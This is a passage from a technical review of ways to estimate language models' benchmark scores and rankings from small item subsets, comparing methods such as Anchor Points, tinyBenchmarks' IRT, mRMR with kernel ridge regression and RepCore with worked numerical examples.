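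Step 2 minimizes the total distance, which can leave a few unusual items far from any anchor point. Minimizing the covering radius instead would bring anchor points closer to these items but fit the typical items less well. Vivek and colleagues found a small group of such items that the anchor points represented poorly, regardless of the random seed and number of points. They warn that this could hide poor performance on rare cases such as low-resource languages.

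The main test of Anchor Points used 10 randomly chosen combinations of models and prompts, out of 87, as source models and ranked the other 77, repeating this 100 times. Kendall's tau, averaged over subsets of 1 to 30 items, was 0.61 for Anchor Points and 0.53 for random sampling. The gain doesn't seem to come from using confidence instead of pass or fail, which could matter with so few items, because random items scored by confidence reached no more than 0.52.

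Ten anchor points also predicted 80% of the target models' individual answers correctly. A simpler method predicted 79% correctly. It ran the target on ten random items, found the source model with the most similar answers, and copied that model's answers to the remaining items.

The benefit does not last as the subset grows. Vivek and colleagues report that the correlation levels off at around 100 anchor points and that large sets can do worse than random ones. Yauney and colleagues later found much the same on newer models. The method also needs source models that resemble the targets. Vivek and colleagues recommend a diverse group of source models but have no theory for choosing them. The method is also harder to use with many commercial models because they don't output their confidence, which leaves only passes and failures.

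### Placing items by their text

An evaluator with no source results can choose items using the text of the questions. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. The evaluator then groups questions with similar lists and keeps one from each group.

Choosing items by their embeddings spreads a subset over topics but does little to improve estimates of models' scores or rankings. In the Anchor Points experiments, items chosen with a general-purpose embedding model had an average tau of 0.33, compared with 0.53 for random sampling. An embedding model trained on the task itself did about as well as random sampling, though results varied widely between tasks.

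*EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) used a newer embedding model to choose 100 items from each of four benchmarks. On all four, the tau was within 0.01 of the tau for random sampling. In Ling and colleagues' comparison, such methods did much worse than random sampling.

This is probably because questions with similar wording can require quite different skills. "What is 17 × 23?" and "Is 17 × 23 prime?" look alike, but a model can answer the second without multiplying.

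### Placing items by the demands they make

An item's text can also be used to rate what the item requires. Zhou and colleagues built ADeLe, a collection of 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each item from 0 to 5 on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and modeling other people's minds, using written rubrics with examples for each level. A further scale measures how hard it is to guess the right answer. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

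The ratings show which abilities a benchmark doesn't test. Most of the 20 benchmarks didn't test spatial reasoning or modeling minds. A subset can't cover an ability that the full benchmark doesn't test, so an evaluator who needs to measure one of these abilities has to find items elsewhere.

Because items can't cover every combination of demand levels, Zhou and colleagues study one demand at a time. To measure how a model handles level 3 of logical reasoning, they use items rated 3 on logical reasoning and no higher than 3 on any other demand. If the model fails one, another demand is less likely to be the cause. This method requires items in 90 groups (18 demands with five levels each) instead of 609 trillion combinations. Even so, the collection had no item for the lowest level of natural science knowledge.

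Zhou and colleagues also made a smaller version of ADeLe called ADeLe-Light. For each item, they found the ten items with the most similar ratings and calculated the average squared distance to them. They treated items with a very small average as redundant and randomly removed 90% of these. The remaining 6,179 items, 38% of the full collection, gave the 15 models in the study ability profiles similar to those from the full collection. Removing only items that closely resemble others keeps rare combinations of demands, which a random sample of the same size would often lose. Zhou and colleagues still recommend the full collection for final results.

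*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used 16 of these demands to choose much smaller subsets. It compressed the ratings to three dimensions, clustered the items and kept one from each cluster. To estimate a model's score on the full benchmark, it combines the cluster-weighted average on the chosen items with a prediction, based on the ratings, of how the model would do on the others. Rating an item takes 16 calls to a language model, whereas the IRT method used for comparison needed answers from about 300 source models. A faster version, Scales++ Lite, predicts the ratings with a small neural network and processed 28,659 items in under 20 minutes.

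Scales++ had an average error of 2.9 points on the 95 newest models when it used 143 of those items, which make up 0.5% of the six benchmarks in an older leaderboard. The paper reports that this error is 63% lower than that of random sampling, which implies a random-sampling error of about 8 points.

The random-sampling baseline is suspiciously bad. By the standard error formula, 143 random items should give an average error of about 3.3 points for a model that scores 60%. In a later test with 2% of the items, the formula gives 1.6 points, but the reported error for random sampling is still 8.1. This may be because the full score weights the six benchmarks equally, while 84% of the items come from two of them. An evaluator could correct for this imbalance by sampling from each benchmark separately. Scales++ may therefore be only slightly better than a well-designed random sample.

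Bean and colleagues argue that items shouldn't be chosen using earlier models' answers, because a model's future failures may not resemble those of earlier models. Their test gives this argument little support. They chose items using models based on Llama and estimated the scores of other models. With 2% of the items, clustering by the source models' answers had an error of 1.6 points, while Scales++, which uses rated demands, had an error of 1.9. The main advantage of rated demands is therefore that they work when nobody has run the benchmark before.

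Results also varied between benchmarks. Averaged over all subset sizes, the error on MMLU was 2.4 points with rated demands and 3.5 with IRT. On ARC it was 11.1 with rated demands and 5.1 with IRT. The ARC results are noisy because the benchmark has only 1,172 items, so some of its subsets contained only five or six.

### Placing items by what they activate in a model

EffiEval chooses items based on the neurons they use in one model, which Wang and colleagues call the indicator. The indicator runs on every item, and the method records which neurons contribute most to each answer. It then builds the subset by repeatedly adding the item that covers the most new neurons.

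For example, suppose item 1 activates neurons a, b, c and d, item 2 activates a, b and c, and item 3 activates e and f. The method takes item 1 first. Item 2 would then add no new neurons and item 3 would add two, so the method takes item 3 next. The method may not find the best subset, but it always covers at least 63% as many neurons as the best subset of the same size.

The table shows Kendall's tau for 17 models with 100 items from each benchmark.

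| Benchmark | EffiEval | tinyBenchmarks | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| ARC | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| HellaSwag | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

On GSM8K, EffiEval ranked models much more accurately than random sampling, putting about 3 of the 136 pairs of models in the wrong order compared with about 9. The benefit on the other benchmarks was small. EffiEval's average score error on GSM8K was higher, however, at 4.1 points compared with 2.9 for random sampling. Covering a space without weights often has this result, because an unusual item counts as much as one that represents hundreds of others.

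The choice of indicator can matter more than the method. With 2,082 MMLU items and Llama 3.1 8B as the indicator, tau was 0.985 and the error was 0.9 points. With Qwen2.5 7B, tau fell to 0.888 and the error rose to 10.9 points, whereas random sampling had a tau of 0.968 and an error of 0.9 points. Wang and colleagues say that some questions selected with the Qwen indicators were too easy to separate the models. An evaluator would need results from several models on the full benchmark to notice this problem, but the method is meant to make those results unnecessary.

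Wang and colleagues also compare coverage of MMLU's 57 subjects. They count 46 in the tinyBenchmarks subset, 37 in metabench's, and all 57 in their own set of 2,082 items. Given the sizes of the subjects, 100 random items would cover about 41 on average, and 2,082 random items would almost certainly cover all 57, so the difference mostly reflects the number of items. An evaluator who needs every subject can draw at least one item from each.

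| Space | What makes two items close | What the evaluator needs first | Needs source models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | Models that do well on one do well on the other | Answers from at least 10 models on every item | Yes |
| Text embeddings | Similar wording or meaning | The text | No |
| Rated demands | Similar ratings for reasoning, knowledge and so on | 16 or more ratings per item, or a trained predictor | No |
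| EffiEval | Overlapping sets of active neurons | One open model's internal activity on every item | Only the indicator |

### Creating tasks where the estimate is least certain

All four approaches choose items from an existing benchmark. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) describes ACE, which also creates the tasks. A language model divides a field into areas and narrower capabilities, then writes problems and reference solutions for each capability. For mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini produced 78 capabilities in ten areas and 8,529 tasks in total. It also checked the solutions, and people inspected a sample of the tasks.

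ACE embeds the capabilities' descriptions to place them in a space. It first tests the target model on a few capabilities and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score at every other point and how uncertain each estimate is. The next capability it tests is either the one whose score is most uncertain or the one that would most reduce the average uncertainty over the whole space, depending on which selection rule is used.

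This is closely related to the covering radius. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, uncertainty depends only on which points the evaluator has tested, not on their scores. The first rule therefore tends to pick points far from all the tested ones, often at the edge of the space. The second rule prefers points with many untested neighbors. Scores still affect the choice indirectly, because ACE refits the process after each test, which may change its estimate of how quickly performance varies across the space.

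The method assumes that capabilities with similar descriptions have similar scores. A similar text-based assumption worked poorly for individual questions, but this one is more plausible because each score is an average over about 109 tasks. ACE also can't cover a capability that the language model failed to list. When Afkanpour and colleagues tested five models on all 78 capabilities, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the strongest overall. Claude was ahead in linear algebra and differential equations, and o3-mini in geometry and probability, differences that a single average would hide.

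### When coverage and discrimination conflict

An invented example shows how much the two goals can differ. Suppose an ability scale runs from 0 to 10, and a model passes every item whose difficulty is below its ability. Seven items have difficulties of 1, 3, 5, 6.5, 7, 7.5 and 9. The four source models have abilities of 7.8 (A), 7.2 (B), 6.8 (C) and 6.2 (D). The evaluator will later test two new models, X with an ability of 4 and Y with an ability of 9.5.

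| Difficulties of chosen items | Pairs of A to D separated | Covering radius | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5, 7, 7.5 | 6 of 6 | 6.5 | Tied with D | Tied with A |
| 1, 5, 9 | 0 of 6 | 2 | Below all four | Above all four |
| 1, 5, 7, 9 | 4 of 6 | 2 | Below all four | Above all four |

Of the possible three-item sets, the first is the most discriminating and the second covers the scale best. The two sets share no items. The first ranks all four source models correctly, but it cannot show that the new model X is much weaker than D or that the new model Y is much stronger than A. The second places X and Y correctly but gives all four source models the same score.

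Separating the source models well conflicts with covering the scale because the models are bunched together in ability. If their abilities were spread evenly over the scale, a set that separated them well would also cover it well. Frontier models released around the same time are often close in ability, so evaluators who choose items for discrimination should expect this problem. Vivek and colleagues likewise criticize choosing the most discriminating items because it tends to exclude very easy and very hard ones.

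### Rules that combine the two

The last row of the table uses the simplest combination. The evaluator first chooses enough items to bring the covering radius below a limit, then uses the remaining budget for items that separate the models of interest. Two more items, at 6.5 and 7.5, would separate all four source models as well as X and Y.

A second approach divides the benchmark into cells, for example by topic and difficulty, and picks the most discriminating items within each cell. To estimate the full score, the evaluator weights each cell by its share of the benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues use a similar greedy rule with four difficulty groups, which beat the plain greedy rule on SafetyBench. However, cells with few items offer little choice, and picking the top item in each will favor items whose discrimination was overestimated from the source models.

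A third approach scores each candidate on both properties and updates the scores as the set grows. Navasardyan and Davtyan did this with whole benchmarks in their audit of physical AI, which covers models that have to understand space and objects for uses such as robotics. They had scores for 51 models on 12 benchmarks. At each step they added the benchmark with the highest value of

utility = g × (1 - R²)

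Here g is the Gini coefficient, a measure of how widely the models' scores are spread relative to their average. R² is the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that a regression on the already chosen benchmarks can explain. Because the rule multiplies the two parts, a benchmark that fails to separate models or only repeats the others gets a utility near zero. (A related rule, mRMR, weighs relevance against redundancy when choosing items to predict a score.)

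The first choice was RefSpatial-Bench, which tests whether a model can point to a described location and had the highest g, 0.34. Where2Place, another pointing benchmark, had the second-highest g, 0.27, but model rankings on the two were very similar, with a rho of 0.86. If the ordinary correlation is about the same, RefSpatial-Bench explains 74% of the variation in Where2Place scores, so the utility of Where2Place falls from 0.27 to about 0.07. The procedure therefore chose MindCube, VSI-Bench and BLINK ahead of it. Together with RefSpatial-Bench, these three account for 78.5% of the total utility of all 12 benchmarks.

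Redundant benchmarks also affected the average scores. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged the two most similar pairs of benchmarks, 22 of the 51 models moved at least three places in the ranking. GPT-4o, which was relatively weak at pointing, rose nine places.

Like the discriminability score in *Benchmark²*, the Gini coefficient (g) favors hard benchmarks. CV-Bench and OmniSpatial both have a standard deviation of 6.1 points, but OmniSpatial's g is almost twice as high because its average score is lower. If we counted failures instead of passes, the g of CV-Bench would rise from 0.04 to 0.17, above MindCube's 0.15, while its standard deviation would stay the same.

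The other half of the formula can count noise as new information, because no other benchmark can predict random error. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that noise may explain part of the apparent uniqueness. The rule also leaves out the cost of running each benchmark. MindCube has 21,154 items, about 100 times as many as RefSpatial-Bench, so an evaluator with a limited budget might divide each benchmark's utility by its cost.

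Multidimensional IRT can apply the same idea to individual items. It estimates several abilities for each model and, for each item, a discrimination for each ability. Suppose items P and Q have discriminations of 2 and 1.8 for reasoning and 0 for safety, while item R has 0 for reasoning and 1 for safety. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each item, the information a set of these items gives about an ability is a quarter of the sum of their squared discriminations for that ability.

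| Items | Information about reasoning | Information about safety | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1.81 | 0 | 0 |
| P and R | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

P and Q are the most discriminating items, but together they give no information about safety. Choosing the pair with the highest product selects P and R. (When items measure several abilities at once, the determinant of the information matrix replaces the product.)

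The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) uses this kind of model in BenchMIRT to estimate which abilities are most closely associated with getting each question right. Wiggers reports in *BenchMIRT* that Ai2 fitted the model to results from 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 reasoning and safety benchmarks, and found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety. An evaluator could use such estimates to find questions in a safety benchmark that mostly measure reasoning, and avoid counting them as safety coverage.

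The number of dimensions also depends on the data. Benchmarks about reasoning and safety are likely to produce reasoning and safety dimensions, and a skill that all 100 models have to the same degree would not appear as a dimension. Estimated dimensions therefore cannot replace a list of the topics and skills that the evaluator needs to test.

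## Estimating the full benchmark score from a few items

Items chosen for discrimination, information or coverage usually have a different mix of difficulties from the full benchmark, so the evaluator needs a rule for converting a model's average score on them into an estimate of its full score.

### What the plain average gets wrong

Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy items, 300 medium ones and 200 hard ones. An evaluator runs only 50 of the medium items, because these separate the four source models best. For simplicity, assume each source model passes the same share of the 50 as of all 300 medium items.

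| Source model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Full score | Average on the 50 items | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 30% | 0% | 54% | 30% | -24 |
| Q | 94% | 50% | 5% | 63% | 50% | -13 |
| R | 98% | 70% | 10% | 72% | 70% | -2 |
| S | 100% | 90% | 20% | 81% | 90% | +9 |

These errors are a bias, so more items of the same kind would not reduce them. Running all 300 medium items would give the same four averages. The ranking is right, but the estimated gap between P and S is 60 points instead of 27.

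The simplest repair adds the source models' average error back:

estimate = subset average + (source average on the full benchmark - source average on the subset)

The four models average 67.5% on the full benchmark and 60% on the subset, so the correction adds 7.5 points to every model's subset score. *HoloCosm* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction. It doesn't change the ranking or the gaps between models, which are wider on the subset than on the full benchmark, so P's estimate is still 16.5 points too low and S's is 16.5 points too high.

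A predictor fitted to the source models can correct the gaps as well. In this example a straight line fits all four models exactly:

estimated score = 40.5 + 0.45 × subset average

A target model that passes 60% of the 50 items gets an estimate of 67.5%. The line also reduces sampling error. Drawing 50 medium items at random gives the subset average a standard error of 6.3 points, and multiplying by the slope, 0.45, reduces this to 2.9 points in the estimate. With 50 random items from the whole benchmark, the standard error would be 6.5 points.

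This gain depends on the target model following the same line as the source models. A model that passes all 50 items gets an estimate of 85.5%, the highest the line can give, even if it also solves most of the hard items and scores 95% on the full benchmark.

### tinyBenchmarks

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used item response theory to fill in the answers that the evaluator didn't collect. Their IRT model is a 2PL with several abilities per model. The method has five steps:

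1. Fit the IRT model to the source models' answers, which gives each item a difficulty and a discrimination for each ability.
2. Group items with similar parameters and keep the item nearest the center of each group. Its weight is the group's share of the benchmark.
3. Run the target model on the kept items and find the abilities that make its answers most likely, leaving the item parameters fixed.
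4. Use those abilities to calculate the target's chance of passing each item it didn't run. Average the real results and these predicted chances over the whole benchmark. This is the performance-IRT estimate, or p-IRT.
5. Mix p-IRT with the weighted average of the kept items. This is the generalized version, gp-IRT:

gp-IRT = λ × weighted average + (1 - λ) × p-IRT

For example, suppose we run a target model on 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items and it passes 62. If its predicted chance of passing averages 70% across the other 900, we expect it to pass 630 of them, so the p-IRT estimate is (62 + 630)/1,000 = 69.2%.

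The mixing weight λ balances two kinds of error. The weighted average has little bias but varies with the choice of items. The p-IRT estimate varies less, but it is biased if the IRT model describes the answers badly. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore use

λ = b² / (b² + v)

where b is the typical error of the IRT predictions, measured on source models left out of the fit, and v is the variance of the weighted average. For items chosen by grouping, they set v to a quarter of the variance of a random sample. If b is 3 points and the item scores have a variance of 0.2, then v is 0.2/(4 × 100) = 0.0005 and λ is 0.0009/0.0014 = 0.64. With a weighted average of 66%, gp-IRT gives 0.64 × 66 + 0.36 × 69.2 = 67.1%. With only 25 items, λ would fall to 0.31 and most of the estimate would come from the IRT model.

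One advantage of this approach is that it can estimate a model's abilities from its answers on several benchmarks at once. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, combined six benchmarks at the time, so 100 items from each gave 600 answers for the estimate.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on this leaderboard and on MMLU, with 395 models, and on two smaller collections, HELM Lite and AlpacaEval 2.0. With 100 items per benchmark, the average error was about 2 points. On MMLU, the error was above 4 points for only one of 99 test models. Random sampling needed about 400 items per benchmark to do as well on the leaderboard, and more than 400 on MMLU. For a model that scores 60%, the standard error formula also predicts an average error of about 2 points with 400 random items.

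They also tested later models, using the newest quarter of the 395 models as targets and the rest as source models. For targets released between December 30, 2023 and January 18, 2024, the average error on MMLU was 1.9 points. The errors were similar in a harder version that used only the oldest quarter as source models. The targets in that version covered about three months of releases on the leaderboard and six months on AlpacaEval.

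Models released within three months of each other may differ little in ability. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the method could make extrapolation errors if ability rises rapidly, and they recommend refitting it regularly with newer models. Another test used 40 models specialized in areas such as code, biology or finance. Grouping items directly by which source models passed them gave much larger errors on these models, while the accuracy of grouping by IRT parameters was only slightly affected.

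### Choosing items as in a regression

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) estimates the full score without IRT. It treats each item as a possible predictor, the full score as the quantity to predict, and each source model as one data point. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades and have standard methods for choosing the predictors and fitting the weights.

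For choosing items, Bowyer and colleagues use minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR). It looks for items that track the full score and don't repeat one another. It measures both properties with mutual information, which is how much knowing one result reduces the uncertainty about another. For two pass/fail items, the evaluator counts how many models fall into each of the four combinations of results, then adds up

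share of models × log₂(share of models / share expected if the items were unrelated)

Suppose 50 of 100 source models pass item A and 50 pass item B. If the items were unrelated, about 25 models would fall into each combination. In fact 40 pass both, 40 fail both, 10 pass only A and 10 pass only B:

2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.28 bits

Item C is less closely related to A. Thirty models pass both, 30 fail both, 20 pass only A and 20 pass only C, so A and C share 0.03 bits of information. If their columns were identical, they would share one bit.

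mRMR then builds the subset one item at a time:

1. Calculate each item's relevance, its mutual information with the full score, and start with the most relevant item.
2. For every other item, calculate the redundancy, its average mutual information with the items already in the subset.
3. Add the item with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy, and repeat from step 2.

If A is picked first, and B and C have relevances of 0.5 and 0.3 bits, their ratios of relevance to redundancy are about 1.8 and 10. The rule picks C next, although B tracks the full score better. Bowyer and colleagues also tried subtracting redundancy from relevance and using relevance alone, but the ratio gave better predictions than either.

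### Ridge and kernel ridge regression

The predictor gives each chosen item a weight:

estimated score = w₀ + w₁ × item 1 + w₂ × item 2 + ...

Ordinary regression would pick the weights that best reproduce the source models' scores. But 5% of MMLU-Pro is about 600 items, and with 30 source models there are countless sets of weights that reproduce all 30 scores perfectly. Most of them would be useless for a new model. Ridge regression avoids extreme weights by minimizing

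sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights

This λ is unrelated to the one in gp-IRT. The penalty spreads weight over similar items, so two items with identical columns get the same weight. Bowyer and colleagues choose λ by leaving out one source model at a time and predicting its score.

Ridge regression assumes that each item contributes separately. Passing two particular items may say more about a model than the two passes would suggest on their own, and kernel ridge regression can allow for this by also giving a weight to every pair of items. Six hundred items form about 180,000 pairs, but the method never has to list them. It compares models instead:

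similarity = (number of chosen items that both models pass + 1)²

The estimate for a target model is a weighted sum of its similarities to the source models, so the method fits only 30 weights, one per source model. Each similarity uses the square of the number of chosen items that both models pass, which also accounts for pairs of items. For example, two models that both pass 3 of the chosen items share 3 pairs of passed items, and the square includes those pairs.

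### Results when the targets resemble the source models

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on seven benchmarks from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 448 models, and six from HELM Lite, with 79 to 83 models. They used 15, 30 or 50 source models, picked to cover the whole range of scores, and kept 5%, 10% or 15% of the items. Each experiment used five splits into source and target models.

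With 30 or 50 source models, mRMR with kernel ridge had the lowest errors and the best rankings. The table shows the leaderboard results with 30 source models and 10% of the items. In the last two columns, the source models come from the weaker half of the leaderboard and the targets are the top 30%. AIPW fits a separate regression for each target model and uses it to correct the model's average score on a random subset. "Random search" fits a predictor to each of 10,000 random subsets and keeps the one that works best on source models left out of the fit.

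| Method | Error, similar targets | Kendall's tau, similar targets | Error, stronger targets | Kendall's tau, stronger targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, kernel ridge | 1.54 | 0.84 | 10.54 | 0.51 |
| mRMR, ridge | 1.79 | 0.82 | 11.35 | 0.39 |
| gp-IRT | 1.85 | 0.80 | 3.67 | 0.73 |
| Random search, kernel ridge | 1.86 | 0.80 | 10.38 | 0.60 |
| AIPW | 2.38 | 0.77 | 2.89 | 0.77 |
| Random, plain average | 2.80 | 0.77 | 3.12 | 0.76 |
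| Anchor Points | 3.77 | 0.74 | 9.04 | 0.69 |

(The errors are in points, averaged so that benchmarks on which the models' scores are close together count more.)

When the target models resemble the source models, mRMR with kernel ridge has a little over half the error of random sampling. By the standard error formula, a random sample would need about 27% of the benchmark to match the accuracy this method gets from 10%.

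The choice of items accounts for the better ranking. In a separate comparison on mRMR's subsets, the plain average ranked models with a tau of 0.825 and kernel ridge with 0.822, so an evaluator who only wants a ranking can skip the regression. The regression matters more for estimating scores, because mRMR mostly picks items of medium difficulty, as in the example with 50 medium items. Kernel ridge also helps other selection methods, such as Anchor Points, which did much better when kernel ridge replaced its weighted average.

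mRMR was also more stable than the other competitive methods, meaning that it picked more of the same items when the source models changed. This is useful for a subset that an evaluator wants to publish or reuse. On pass/fail data it was orders of magnitude faster than comparable methods, which have to fit an IRT model, group items or search through thousands of subsets.

Prediction error rose little, if at all, for a new family of models. For each of five families, including Qwen and Llama, Bowyer and colleagues removed every member from the source models and used the family as targets. The error of mRMR with kernel ridge stayed at 1.5 points, while gp-IRT's rose from 1.8 to 2.1. This suggests that the source models mainly need to cover the target's level of performance.

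The predictor was less accurate on new (target) models than on the source models. The root mean squared error of mRMR with kernel ridge was 0.6 points for source models on ARC and averaged 1.9 points for target models over the seven benchmarks.

### Where mRMR loses

As the table shows, mRMR can fail badly when the target models are much stronger than the source models. Its error rises from 1.5 to 10.5 points, more than three times the error of random sampling, and it misorders about a quarter of the pairs of target models. The error is still 7.6 points when the source models come from the bottom 70% instead of the bottom half.

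This error is probably a systematic underestimate. If the errors were scattered around zero, their average size would be about 80% of their root mean square, but here it is 93%, so most are similar in size. Bowyer and colleagues observed the same tendency even with similar targets, with estimates too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. They advise against using these subsets for models far above or below the source models, since these may pass or fail every chosen item. They recommend the method mainly for checkpoints during training and for comparing variants of non-frontier models.

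gp-IRT is much less affected, but its error still doubles. None of the methods was clearly better than random sampling here. AIPW had slightly lower errors, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

mRMR also struggles with few source models, because it has to estimate mutual information from very little data. With 15 source models, two unrelated items will share about 0.05 bits by chance, more than items A and C share in the earlier example. Relevance is also hard to estimate. The method looks at the five models closest in full score that had the same result on the item, and sets the relevance to zero if there are too few. An item therefore needs at least six passes and six failures, which with 15 source models leaves only items that 6 to 9 of them passed. In Bowyer and colleagues' tests with too few source models, gp-IRT gave the lowest errors, although its rankings were worse.

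Lin and colleagues tested several of these methods with only six source models. Their 15 benchmark set-ups cover language, images, driving and agents, and each scores the same answers on 2 to 14 metrics. In driving, for example, route completion is only one possible metric. The baseline methods chose 20% of the items using one metric and were then tested on the other metrics. Each of the five baselines, including mRMR with ridge, had a larger error than random sampling in at least 70% of these comparisons.

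Results varied between benchmarks. Even with the best choice of metric, mRMR's error on a story-writing benchmark was more than twice that of random sampling (0.67 compared with 0.29, in standard deviations of the targets' scores). On one driving benchmark, mRMR's error was lower than that of random sampling (0.37 compared with 0.58).

HoloCosm, Lin and colleagues' own method, starts from the best of 128 random subsets and swaps items to reduce the source models' errors on all metrics at once. Its average error was 35% lower than that of random sampling. Some of that reduction may come from the correction described earlier, since the random baseline apparently used a plain average. But the correction can't change rankings, so the rise in Spearman's rho from 0.884 to 0.915 must come from the choice of items.

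Continuous scores are a third difficulty for mRMR. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on two summarization datasets, where models' summaries were scored by measures such as word overlap with a reference. mRMR usually beat Anchor Points and gp-IRT but was not consistently better than random search. Plain ridge worked better than kernel ridge, probably because a continuous score already contains the detail that pairs of pass/fail items provide.

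They also tested predictions of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, on four programming benchmarks. They chose the items using single attempts and predicted pass@k for k up to 64. Anchor Points' items clearly worked best when the subset had 10% or 15% of the items, with either kind of regression. Anchor Points keeps a broader mix of items than mRMR, whose preference for items of medium difficulty is a disadvantage here because difficulty changes with k. For example, an item that a model solves on 30% of single attempts has a pass@8 of 1 - 0.7⁸ = 94%, so it becomes easy.

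### Using internal activations when source models are scarce

With ten source models, an item's column in the response matrix is just ten passes or failures, and many different items have identical columns. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, get more information from each source model by recording its hidden state, the list of numbers in its final layer when it produces the last word fragment of its answer. Their method, RepCore, works as follows:

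1. Run the source models on every item and record their hidden states and results.
2. Train a small network to compress each hidden state to 32 numbers from which it can predict whether the answer was correct. Each source model has its own first layer, because hidden states from different models aren't directly comparable.
3. Average the 32 numbers over the source models, group similar items, and keep the item closest to the center of each group.
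4. Run the target model on the kept items. Fit a line that predicts its result on an item from the share of source models that passed it, and use the line to fill in the remaining items.

The regression in step 4 is different from Bowyer and colleagues'. Its data points are items instead of source models, and it fits a separate line for each target. The estimate it produces is

subset average + slope × (source average on the full benchmark - source average on the subset)

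When the slope is 1, this is the simple correction that Lin and colleagues use. Fitting the slope allows for targets whose results depend more or less on item difficulty than the source average does.

Zhang and colleagues tested RepCore on five benchmarks with 90 to 101 models each, ten of which were source models. The table shows averages over the five benchmarks.

| Items run | Error, random | Error, gp-IRT | Error, RepCore | Spearman's rho, random | Spearman's rho, gp-IRT | Spearman's rho, RepCore |
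|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

RepCore is the best of the three by small margins with up to 50 items. With 100 items or more, gp-IRT does equally well and doesn't use hidden states. With 30 items, replacing RepCore's hidden states with the ten pass/fail results, and changing nothing else, gave an error of 5.5 points and a rho of 0.85, so using hidden states reduced the error by 0.6 points.

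The method was less sensitive than the others to the number of source models. When five source models were used instead of ten, its error with 30 items rose from 4.9 to 5.2 points, while that of Anchor Points rose from 11.6 to 21.0. The mix of source models mattered more than the number. When all ten were strong, the error was 9.2 points and rho was 0.78, much worse than random sampling. An evaluator who can afford ten source models should therefore include some weak ones.

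Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods on later models, drawing the source models from the oldest 30 and using all the others as targets. With 30 items, RepCore's error was 5.0 points, compared with 4.9 for gp-IRT and 6.0 for random sampling. Its rho was 0.853, only slightly higher than the 0.845 for random sampling.

Recording hidden states added only about 0.4% to the time needed to run the source models. The main restriction is that the source models must be open, since companies don't give access to the hidden states of closed ones. The target can be any model, because the evaluator only needs its answers. Zhang and colleagues tested only pass/fail benchmarks and didn't compare RepCore with mRMR.

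### Choosing a method

The best method depends mostly on how many source models the evaluator has, whether they resemble the targets, and how the benchmark scores its items.

| Source models | Type of score | Items to run | How to estimate the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Random, spread over benchmarks or topics | Plain average, weighted like the full benchmark |
| 5 to 15 | Pass/fail | Up to about 50: RepCore if the source models are open, otherwise gp-IRT's items. More than that: random or BestRand | The method's own estimate, or the plain average for random and BestRand |
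| 5 to 15 | Several metrics | Random, or HoloCosm | Plain average plus the source correction |
| 30 or more | Pass/fail | mRMR | Kernel ridge, or the plain average for rankings |
| 30 or more | Continuous | Random search | Ridge |
| 10 or more | pass@k | Anchor Points | Ridge, fitted again for each k |
| Any number, all much weaker than the targets | Pass/fail | Random | Plain average or AIPW |

These boundaries are rough because the studies tested only a few different numbers of source models. The evidence is weakest for 5 to 15 source models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, gp-IRT estimated scores better than random sampling did, but Ling and colleagues found no advantage with five source models and 10% of the items. The number of items may explain the difference, since the IRT predictions help most when there are few answers to average.

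Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, that item parameters fitted to only 18 models were unstable. Their results cover 35 benchmarks with more than 61,000 items, and newer models than most of this literature, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They embedded each question together with its answer or tests, then chose 70 to 200 items for the whole collection so that every item was similar to at least one chosen item. This method preserved scores better than 12 alternatives.

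This seems to contradict the earlier finding that text embeddings rarely beat random sampling within one benchmark. But with two to six items per benchmark, much of the task is to include every benchmark, and the methods that ranked items by past scores tended to take many items from the same benchmark. Yao and colleagues' method also relied partly on model results, because they used 12 models to tune its settings.

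Yao and colleagues also point out that errors can cancel in a combined score. If a subset overestimates a model's mathematics score by 5 points and underestimates its programming score by 5 points, the average of the two is still correct. An evaluator who reports results by subject should therefore check the error for each subject.

All the methods in the table that use source models need a nearly complete response matrix, which evaluators often don't have. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) addresses the case where earlier models answered different items. It represents each model by embeddings of that model's responses, so evaluators can compare two models even if they answered none of the same items.

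## Choosing each item after seeing the last answer

Adaptive testing chooses each item based on the model's earlier answers, whereas a fixed subset gives every model the same items. A strong model therefore soon gets hard items, and a weak one gets easy items. Educational testers call this computerized adaptive testing and use it in exams such as nurse licensing exams.

### The algorithm

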